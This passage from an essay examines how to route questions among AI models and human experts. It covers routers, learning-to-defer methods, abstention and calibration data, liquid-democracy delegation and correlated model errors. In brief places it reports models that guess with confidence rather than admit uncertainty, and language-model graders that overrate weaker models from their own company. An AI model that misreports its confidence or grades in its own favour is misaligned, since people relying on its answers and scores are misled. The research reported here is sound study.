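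Their data also allowed a fairly direct test of trust by domain. The prompts came from 17 existing benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers picked a model using the training prompts, then used it for all the test prompts. When they charged each answer at its actual cost, this method beat random choice at the two lowest budgets. When they charged each model's average cost instead, it was no better than random choice at any budget. Its apparent advantage had come from calling the expensive model on benchmarks where its answers were short. The test was limited because a benchmark is not the same as a subject, and because each benchmark had only about 150 training prompts, too few to detect a small lead.

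A router that estimated difficulty did no better. The researchers built one for two models, and its accuracy was within a point of choosing between them at random at the same cost. Routing added little once the right two models were on the list.

The model that does best on the training data doesn't always do best on other subjects, however. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, the router that almost always picked the smallest model had learned from general instructions, for which that model was the right choice 79% of the time. On new instructions of the same kind, the router scored 8 percentage points below perfect choice. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 39%, compared with 83% for perfect choice. Changing the information the router had about each prompt made no difference, because it had learned to ignore all of it.

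Routers can also use the strongest model too often. In *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026), several routers sent more prompts to GPT-4 as their budget grew, in some cases nearly all of them, including prompts that cheaper models handled equally well. Routers can avoid both extremes. On RouterBench, *LLMRank*, which ranks models using readable features of the prompt, achieved 89% of the value that perfect choices would have achieved, counting both cost and quality.

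The possible gain from routing can change when new kinds of question arrive. In *ReForge*, He and Liu (2026) replayed recordings of network speeds to test five programs that adjust the quality of streamed video. On five sets of recordings from 3G phone networks, the best single program scored 1.584, and choosing the best program for each set scored 1.587, so routing by set could add only 0.003. Across nine sets, including 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi, the best single program scored 1.664, and choosing the best for each set scored 1.861.

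A language model wrote the routing rules for this test as if-then statements about the connection's recent speed. The rules did not use sleeping experts or a bandit. The first rules, based only on the 3G recordings, scored 1.427 on the nine sets, well below the best single program. He and Liu then let the language model revise the rules each time a new network arrived, and accepted a revision only if it raised the average score without noticeably lowering the score on any earlier network. The final rules scored 1.794, about two thirds of the way from the best single program to the best program for each set.

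## Where people and AI systems each know more, and whether they know when to abstain

The routers in the last section chose only among language models. When the choice also includes people, choosing by context gives them influence only where they still do better than the models. Where they do better is changing quickly in some fields and hardly at all in others.

### Medicine, forecasting and research

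AI has a large measured lead over people in medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking about the patient's history, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as the results arrive. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a simulated panel of clinical experts inside the system. For counting influence, that panel is one advisor, because one company runs all of it.

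EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally give its hardest cases to specialists or teams, and simulated cases can't show whether patients would do better. An earlier version already led in mid-2025, scoring between 80% and 85.5% against 20% for physicians without references. The gap between MAI-DxO and unaided physicians has therefore stayed at 60 points or a little more, but it narrows to 47 when physicians can look things up.

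AI's lead over physicians is smaller on real patients' records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The study had only 76 such cases, so the difference is about nine patients, and the model, o1, is now old.

"Medicine" may also be too broad a context. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found that, for patients with acute poisoning, physicians were significantly better at the current diagnosis, while both language models scored higher on prognosis. One model, DeepSeek, was nearly perfect at listing the other diseases a doctor should rule out. But HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis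 and weaker at listing alternatives. A hospital that wanted to divide the work by task couldn't rely on either result without checking it on its own patients.

In forecasting, people and AI are about level. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions about coming events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The teams' head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score in each tournament:

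| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. At −0.3 the difference is negligible, and with a p-value of 0.935 it could easily be chance. The gap widened for two tournaments, then nearly vanished within a year. Individual professionals kept their lead a little longer. Nine out of ten beat every bot in spring 2026, and four out of ten did in summer.

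The spring results also hint at differences by type of question. The bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns that the samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. It also points out that a bot with a good record in one niche may have a poor overall record and so never make the team, which is the weakness of a single ranking described earlier.

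The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people selected for their exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI matches the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions as an open challenge, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

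In AI research, whether people or AI systems know more has less to do with the subject than with whether results can be scored quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents could train a model, look at the score and try again. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts at judging which experiments to run. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite evidence that AI's ability at this has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

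People are still better than AI systems at judging a proposal before there are any results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

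Researchers could share a blind spot, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee being right. But two other comparisons suggest the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and experts compared some of them with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. In political economy, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

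A learner also needs a rule such as fixed-share mixing in a field that changes as fast as forecasting did between 2025 and 2026. Without one, if a forecaster has made 40 fewer errors than a model and the model then starts to err five percentage points less often than the forecaster, the model will take another 800 questions to catch up.

### Learning when to hand a question to a person

In sleeping-experts methods, each advisor decides when to abstain. In "learning to defer", a trained system makes that decision, either letting the model answer a question or passing it to a person. The simplest version passes on every question where the model's confidence is below some threshold, which ignores how accurate the person is. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a letter and the doctor has a 60% chance, the model should keep it. If the chances are 90% and 97%, the letter should go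 to the doctor, unless the seven-point improvement doesn't justify the doctor's time.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one system to make both judgements. It needs a file of old questions $x$ with the correct answer $y$ and the person's answer $m$. The system has one output for each possible answer and an extra one, written $\perp$, for "ask the person". The outputs are positive and sum to 1. Training minimises the total over all old questions of

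$$-\ln q_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\ln q_\perp(x),$$

where $q$ stands for the outputs and $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the system for putting weight on the correct answer. The second rewards it for putting weight on "ask the person", but only on questions that the person got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough system, each output ends up proportional to a probability of being right. Suppose that for a certain type of letter the correct answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and that the doctor is right 80% of the time. The outputs for "yes", "no" and "ask the doctor" are then in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44%. The last is the largest, so the letter goes to the doctor. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends the method to several people by giving each their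 own extra output. If a lawyer is right on 60% of such letters, the lawyer's output enters the ratio at 0.6, and the doctor still gets the letter.

Such a division can beat both the person and the model. Take 1,000 letters, of which 700 are routine and 300 difficult:

| | Routine (700) | Difficult (300) | All letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 70% | 87.5% |
| Person | 90% | 85% | 88.5% |
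| Model on routine, person on difficult | 95% | 85% | 92.0% |

The person keeps 30% of the letters. If the system misjudges the type of one letter in five, accuracy falls to 90.4%, which is still better than either alone, and the person's share rises to 38%. But if an update raises the model's accuracy on difficult letters to 86%, one point above the person's, the best division assigns every letter to the model.

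All this assumes a file in which the person has answered every old question. A service that starts without one has to learn as it goes, and it then has a gap in its records: whenever the model answers alone, nobody finds out what the person would have said. The learner can fill the gap by asking everyone about a random sample of questions and scaling up the sampled losses, as it does when it buys only one opinion per letter. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied learners that can afford to see only some outcomes. With $N$ advisors and an average of $m$ sampled questions out of $T$, Hedge has an expected regret of at most

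$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

For one model, one person and 10,000 questions in a context, this is 527 with 500 sampled questions and 263 with 2,000. With ten people and 500 sampled questions, it is 979, and the learner has to collect 5,000 human opinions to find out which person to trust in which context before it can save any human work.

Experiments in breast cancer screening suggest that the division can work in practice. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learned at which AI scores to accept the AI's judgement and at which to defer to clinicians. On recorded mammograms, the system was more accurate than the clinicians or the AI alone. Compared with the British practice of having two people read each image, it cut false alarms by 25% without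 missing more cancers and reduced the clinicians' work by 66%.

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women used an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and nearly all the others were read by one, who could also see the AI's assessment. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this arrangement found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. A person still read every image, and the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that the combination beats two radiologists but not whether it beats the AI.

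Showing people the AI's answer is less reliable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. Few experiments divided the cases between person and AI beforehand. In most, the person had to decide case by case whether to trust the AI, a decision that a learning-to-defer system makes instead.

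### Do advisors abstain on the right questions?

If advisors knew exactly which questions they would get wrong, the learner would need neither contexts nor a system for deferring. Language models have improved at this but were still far from it in 2025. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when it announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025):

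| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The newer model declined to answer half of the questions but still answered almost as many correctly as the older model, so its abstentions were far from random. More than half of the answers it did give were still wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers. If "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, a guess can only raise the score, and o4-mini ranks above the newer model. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. At $t=0.5$ the deduction is one point, and per hundred questions o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model −4. Some competitions for AI systems still discourage abstaining. Metaculus ranks bots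 by their total score, because a high average over a few questions may be luck. One bot that answered 137 of the 297 questions in spring 2026 came 21st, although its average would have put it in the top five.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Training models to reason made them worse at declining such questions, by 24% on average. The models date from 2025, and nobody could have answered the questions, so the result doesn't show how well a model declines questions that it can't answer but another advisor could.

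Forecasting allows a cleaner test of abstention. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current prediction market price, which is itself a probability. A forecaster with nothing to add can abstain by repeating the price, just as a sleeping advisor is treated as repeating the learner's forecast. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. So 84% of them would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

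Human specialists have the same difficulty. Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 physicians two easier and two harder cases. Accuracy fell from 55% on the easier cases to 6% on the harder ones, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A rule that physicians abstain below a set confidence level would therefore have let through many wrong diagnoses or excluded many correct ones.

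People's confidence still has some value. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements their researchers felt strongly about, and report that this was important for getting the researchers to agree. The researchers also discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores. Such discussion may be a better way than introspection to find the limits of one's knowledge, but it takes several specialists' time.

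### The cost of answering outside one's domain

An advisor that misjudges these limits can lose influence in the field it knows best, even if it isn't trying to manipulate the system. Suppose a charity receives 500 medical and 500 legal letters in mixed order. A doctor errs on 5% of the medical letters and 50% of the legal ones. An AI model answers every letter and errs on 20% of each kind. Each advisor has a single weight for both fields, and the learner uses the specialist aggregation rule with its standard learning rate for two advisors and 1,000 rounds, about 0.074.

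Each medical letter earns the doctor an average lead of 0.15 errors over the model, and each legal letter the doctor answers costs 0.30. After all 1,000 letters, the doctor's share of the decision on the next medical letter depends on how many legal ones the doctor has answered:

| Legal letters the doctor answered | Doctor's share on medical letters | Expected errors per 100 medical letters |
|---|---|---|
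| None | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| 125 | 94% | 5.9 |
| 250 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 375 | 6% | 19.1 |
| All 500 | 0.4% | 19.9 |

A few mistakes outside the domain barely lower the doctor's weight, but between 125 and 375 legal letters it collapses. The charity then stops listening to the doctor, even though the doctor is as good at medicine as ever. In the second row, the harm is to the legal letters instead, because the doctor still has 94% of the weight there too. On any legal letter the doctor chooses to answer, the learner's expected error rate is 48%, compared with 20% if it followed the model.

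Separate weights for medical and legal letters solve both problems. The doctor's share on medical letters ends at 99.6% however many legal letters the doctor answers. On legal letters, the doctor starts with the same weight as the model and loses nearly all influence within a few hundred letters. The charity makes about nine extra errors in total while finding this out. The doctor doesn't have to recognize which letters fall outside medicine, as long as the charity can tell medical letters from legal ones.

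However, the charity's list has to separate the kinds of questions on which different advisors do better. If physicians are better at diagnosing poisoning and models at predicting how patients will recover, a single weight for "medical" has the same problem within that category. Contexts also don't help when a doctor is too modest and abstains on questions where they would do better than the model. Suppose the doctor declines every letter about children's medicines, where the doctor would err on 5% and the model errs on 20%. The doctor's weight doesn't change, the regret against the doctor is zero, and the charity keeps making the extra errors. It can discover them only by asking the doctor about some of those letters anyway.

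## Trust by subject in systems that people use

In the methods described so far, an algorithm or an institution works out how much to trust each advisor, but some real systems leave that to their users. Members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate their votes to different people for different subjects, and developers can use one AI model for code and another for translation. Neither system ran a sleeping-experts algorithm or kept a record of losses. People chose by reputation, price and habit as well as by results, so these cases can't test the theorems, but they give some idea of how widely influence spreads when people can choose which advisor to trust on each subject.

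### How members delegated their votes

In liquid democracy, every member can either vote on a question or pass the vote to another member, who can pass it on again. The Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback, a program for this, in May 2010. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) describes the program's three levels of delegation. A global delegation covers everything, an area delegation covers one of 22 subjects, such as environmental policy, and an issue delegation covers one set of competing proposals, such as subsidies for wind turbines or for solar fields.

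*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2025) explains that when a LiquidFeedback member has delegations at several levels, the most specific one counts. Suppose Anna delegates globally to Ben, on environmental policy to Clara, and on the wind and solar issue to David. David casts Anna's vote on that issue, Clara casts it on other environmental issues, and Ben casts it on everything else. If Anna votes herself, the program suspends the delegation for that vote only. The main difference from sleeping experts is that LiquidFeedback gives the weight of a member who stays out to a person the member has named, while a sleeping-experts algorithm sets an absent expert's weight aside for the round.

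Kling and colleagues analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The 13,836 registered users made 14,964 delegations and cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals. Most took little part. Only 3,658 voted more than ten times, and 1,156 voted more than a hundred times. *Liquid feedback dump statistic from : Bundesebene* (Zeidler, 2013) reported in July 2013 that only 2,536 of 13,695 accounts were active.

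Kling and colleagues add the three levels together, so their figures don't show how many members delegated by subject. Mutual delegations give indirect evidence, because the party's system allowed two members to delegate to each other only on different areas or issues. Each member of such a pair therefore trusted the other on something different. These pairs made up a shrinking share of all delegations, and members increasingly delegated to a few prominent people who didn't delegate back.

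### How unequal the votes became

Most voters held no delegated votes, and only 38 ever had more than 100 delegations. The database has about 77 votes per proposal, so a delegate with 100 delegations could outvote everyone else on a typical proposal, unless some of the other voters also held delegations. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rose over the period. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, describe a linguistics professor with so many delegations that, according to *Der Spiegel*, the professor's "vote was like a decree".

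The number of delegations overstates a delegate's influence, however, because the people who delegated may still vote in person. Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, propose counting the votes a delegate can expect to carry. If each member relies on their delegation with probability $p$ and otherwise votes in person, the expected weight is

$$1+\sum_i p^{d_i},$$

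where $d_i$ is the number of steps from member $i$ to the delegate. With $p=0.5$, a delegate with 100 direct delegations can expect to carry 51 votes, but one at the end of a single chain of 100 members can expect only about 2. With $p=0.9$, the figures are 91 and 10.

Nitsche is one of LiquidFeedback's developers, and the 50% in their main example is assumed rather than measured. The model gives good reason to think that passing votes along chains isn't what concentrates power. It does much less to reduce the weight of a delegate whom many members choose directly, and Kling and colleagues found that the party's network was moving towards that pattern.

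Decentralised autonomous organisations are online groups, usually built around a cryptocurrency, whose members vote with tokens and can delegate them. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, studied five of their protocols and concluded that a few highly ranked delegates often gain disproportionate influence, whether or not they share the community's views, because the systems make them the most visible.

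Halpern and colleagues prove that this need not happen. In two of their models, the most votes that anyone carries grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters. But people in those models pick their delegates at random or with a moderate preference for competence, which is quite different from picking from the top of a public ranking. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) proposes encrypting all delegations until voting closes, which would at least keep members from copying popular choices during a vote.

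### How often delegates could decide a vote, and what they did

A delegate's power to change results isn't proportional to the number of votes they carry. Kling and colleagues give the example of three voters with 5, 4 and 1 votes. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, the voter with 5 can pass it with either of the others, but those two can't pass it without the voter with 5. The voters with 4 votes and 1 vote therefore have equal power.

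To measure power in practice, Kling and colleagues checked whether a delegate had enough weight to decide each vote, and whether removing that delegate's votes would have reversed the result. The ability to decide grew roughly in line with the number of votes a delegate carried, and was greater than standard power indices predict. Those indices treat all levels of support as equally likely, but members approved about 71% of proposals on average, close to the two-thirds majority typically required. Actual reversals grew more slowly with the number of votes carried. On average, powerful delegates reversed the result in about a third of the votes they could have decided.

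Without any delegations, 84.9% of results would have been the same. This calculation assumes that nobody who delegated would otherwise have voted, although some surely would have. It accounts for suspended delegations, because they never entered the vote counts.

The largest delegates mostly sided with the majority of votes cast in person, more often than ordinary members did. Before they had many delegations, they were no more likely than others to approve proposals, but afterwards they became more likely to. A fitted curve rises from 69% approval for members with only their own vote to 76% for those carrying 100. Kling and colleagues suspect social pressure. All votes were public, and a "no" from someone with 100 votes would almost certainly have defeated the proposal.

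Members who voted directly became more critical with experience. Their approval rate fell from about 80% in their first votes to below 50% after many. With delegated votes included, approval stayed near 70%. Kling and colleagues call this a stabilising effect, since few proposals would otherwise have reached two thirds. It could equally be described as a small group passing proposals that many experienced voters opposed. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) adds that responsible behaviour by powerful delegates doesn't remove the case for distributing power more evenly.

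The votes only surveyed members' opinions, so the stakes were limited. *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?* (Deseriis, 2022) draws on interviews with developers, elected politicians and delegates. The program had caused a crisis of trust between its supporters and opponents, and the party's board blocked a proposal to give online votes the same force as a party convention. Many users became inactive during a debate about the power of the largest delegates.

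### Do votes go to people who know more?

This question can't be answered from the Pirate Party's data, because there is no recorded right answer to a political proposal. But members who received at least one delegation had typically voted 64 times, compared with 42 for those who delegated and 8 for all voters. Shared opinions mattered less than one might expect. Before the delegation, the two members had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random members. Members may have been deferring to people who knew more, or just to people whose names they kept seeing.

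*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment by Berinsky and colleagues in which people who knew one another answered general knowledge questions and could delegate their votes within their group. The results suggested that votes tended to go to more competent members and that too many rarely went to one person. But there were few groups, and they didn't get significantly more answers right with delegation than with ordinary majority voting.

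Even if every vote goes to someone better informed, delegation can make a group less accurate, because the group loses the separate judgements of those who delegate. Take eleven people voting on a yes-or-no question. One is an expert who is right 75% of the time, the other ten are right 60% of the time, and all err independently:

| Members who delegate to the expert | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|
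| None | 78.4% |
| 1 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 79.1% |
| 3 | 77.6% |
| 4 | 75.9% |
| 5 or more | 75.0% |

One delegation helps the group, but with three or more it does worse than with none. With five, the expert has a majority, so the other opinions no longer affect the result.

Mooers and colleagues prove that, in a model of this kind where voters differ in accuracy, some amount of delegation always improves on having everyone vote. They then tested in the laboratory whether people find the right amount. Participants knew how accurate their own information and the experts' information was, but they delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Groups with delegation did worse than majority voting in three of four comparisons, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In simulations based on the 240 group decisions, majority voting was right more than two thirds of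 the time when the two methods disagreed.

Participants who could abstain instead of delegating did so at about the best rate. When majority voting and voting with abstention gave different answers, voting with abstention was right nearly two thirds of the time. In a second experiment, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and nobody knew their exact accuracy. Delegation again did worst, but majority voting did slightly better than abstention. Abstaining and delegating both reduce the weight of less informed people, but an abstainer's influence passes to everyone who still votes rather than to one expert. Sleeping-experts methods are closer to abstention in this respect.

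### Choosing an AI model for each task

OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of AI models through a single service, and its users choose a model for each request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses OpenRouter traffic totalling over 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The researchers work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their breakdown by task covers May to November 2025 and relies on automatic labels for about 0.25% of prompts, from users who agreed to this in return for a discount. The data leave out people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT directly, companies that buy from a model's developer, and anyone who runs models on their own computers.

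Spending on programming was highly concentrated. Anthropic had more than 60% of it for most of the period, Google about 15%, and OpenAI about 8% by the end. If Anthropic's share was exactly 60%, the effective number of firms was about 2.5. The figures exclude xAI, which gave its model away for part of the period. In role-play, the share of proprietary models fell from about 70% in May to 42% by late 2025, and models with freely available weights took the rest.

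The firms also had very different mixes of work:

| Developer | Main uses of its models on OpenRouter in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, together over 80% |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, about 29% each by the end |
| Google | Broad mix, including translation, science and law; programming about 18% by the end |
| DeepSeek | Role-play and casual chat, often over two thirds |
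| Qwen (Alibaba) | Programming, 40–60% |

In the calculations with invented accuracies, influence spread only if different firms led in different tasks, as they do here. Influence also depended heavily on the mix of questions, and here the mix changed fast. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by November. If a firm had 60% of programming and 10% of everything else, that growth alone would raise its overall share from about 16% to 35%, even if nobody changed their mind about which model was best at each task.

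Use became more evenly spread among models with freely available weights. Two DeepSeek models handled over half of the tokens in late 2024, but a year later no model handled more than a quarter. For the whole year, the token counts of the ten largest developers of such models give an effective number of 4.2 developers.

Individual users spread their trust much less than the market as a whole does. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the most-used model took 79% of tokens in the average OpenRouter account. An account with exactly that share has an effective number of models of at most 1.6. An account may belong to an app that does only one thing, so this doesn't prove that users ignore differences between tasks. But much of the market's variety must come from different customers choosing different models, rather than from each customer dividing work among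 several.

The shares also don't measure which model is best at each task. When xAI's model became free in some consumer apps, its use spread from programming to other tasks. Habit also affects the shares. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher rate than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think the model was the first to solve these users' problems, and that they then built systems around it that would be hard to change. A learner that updated its weights after every answer would not stay with a model for this reason. The shares are also a year old, and they can change quickly. OpenAI's share of programming rose from 2% to 8% in about four months.

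### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from several firms gives less protection against error if the models tend to be wrong together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

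| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if picked at random | 33% | 13% |

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But the reason two models agree matters little to someone who wants a second opinion. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options, and they err independently. If they picked wrong answers at random, an answer they agreed on would be wrong 2.0% of the time. At the Helm rate of agreement, it would be wrong 3.6% of the time. If they also tended to fail on the same questions, so that both were wrong on 10% of them instead of 4%, the figure would rise to 7.9%.

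Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect. The fitted rate of agreement is about 74% for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore give less independence than choosing average ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

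Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had each chosen a quarter of the applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used language models, about 20% got none, roughly what one would expect from five or six independent firms. Some repeated rejection is appropriate, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But counting firms or models would greatly overestimate how many separate chances each applicant had.

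Shared errors can also distort the records used to decide which advisor to trust in each subject. Institutions often use one language model to mark the answers of others. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself. A charity that scored its advisors this way could trust the ones that make the same mistakes as the marker. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each marker against questions with known answers, separately for every model it marks.
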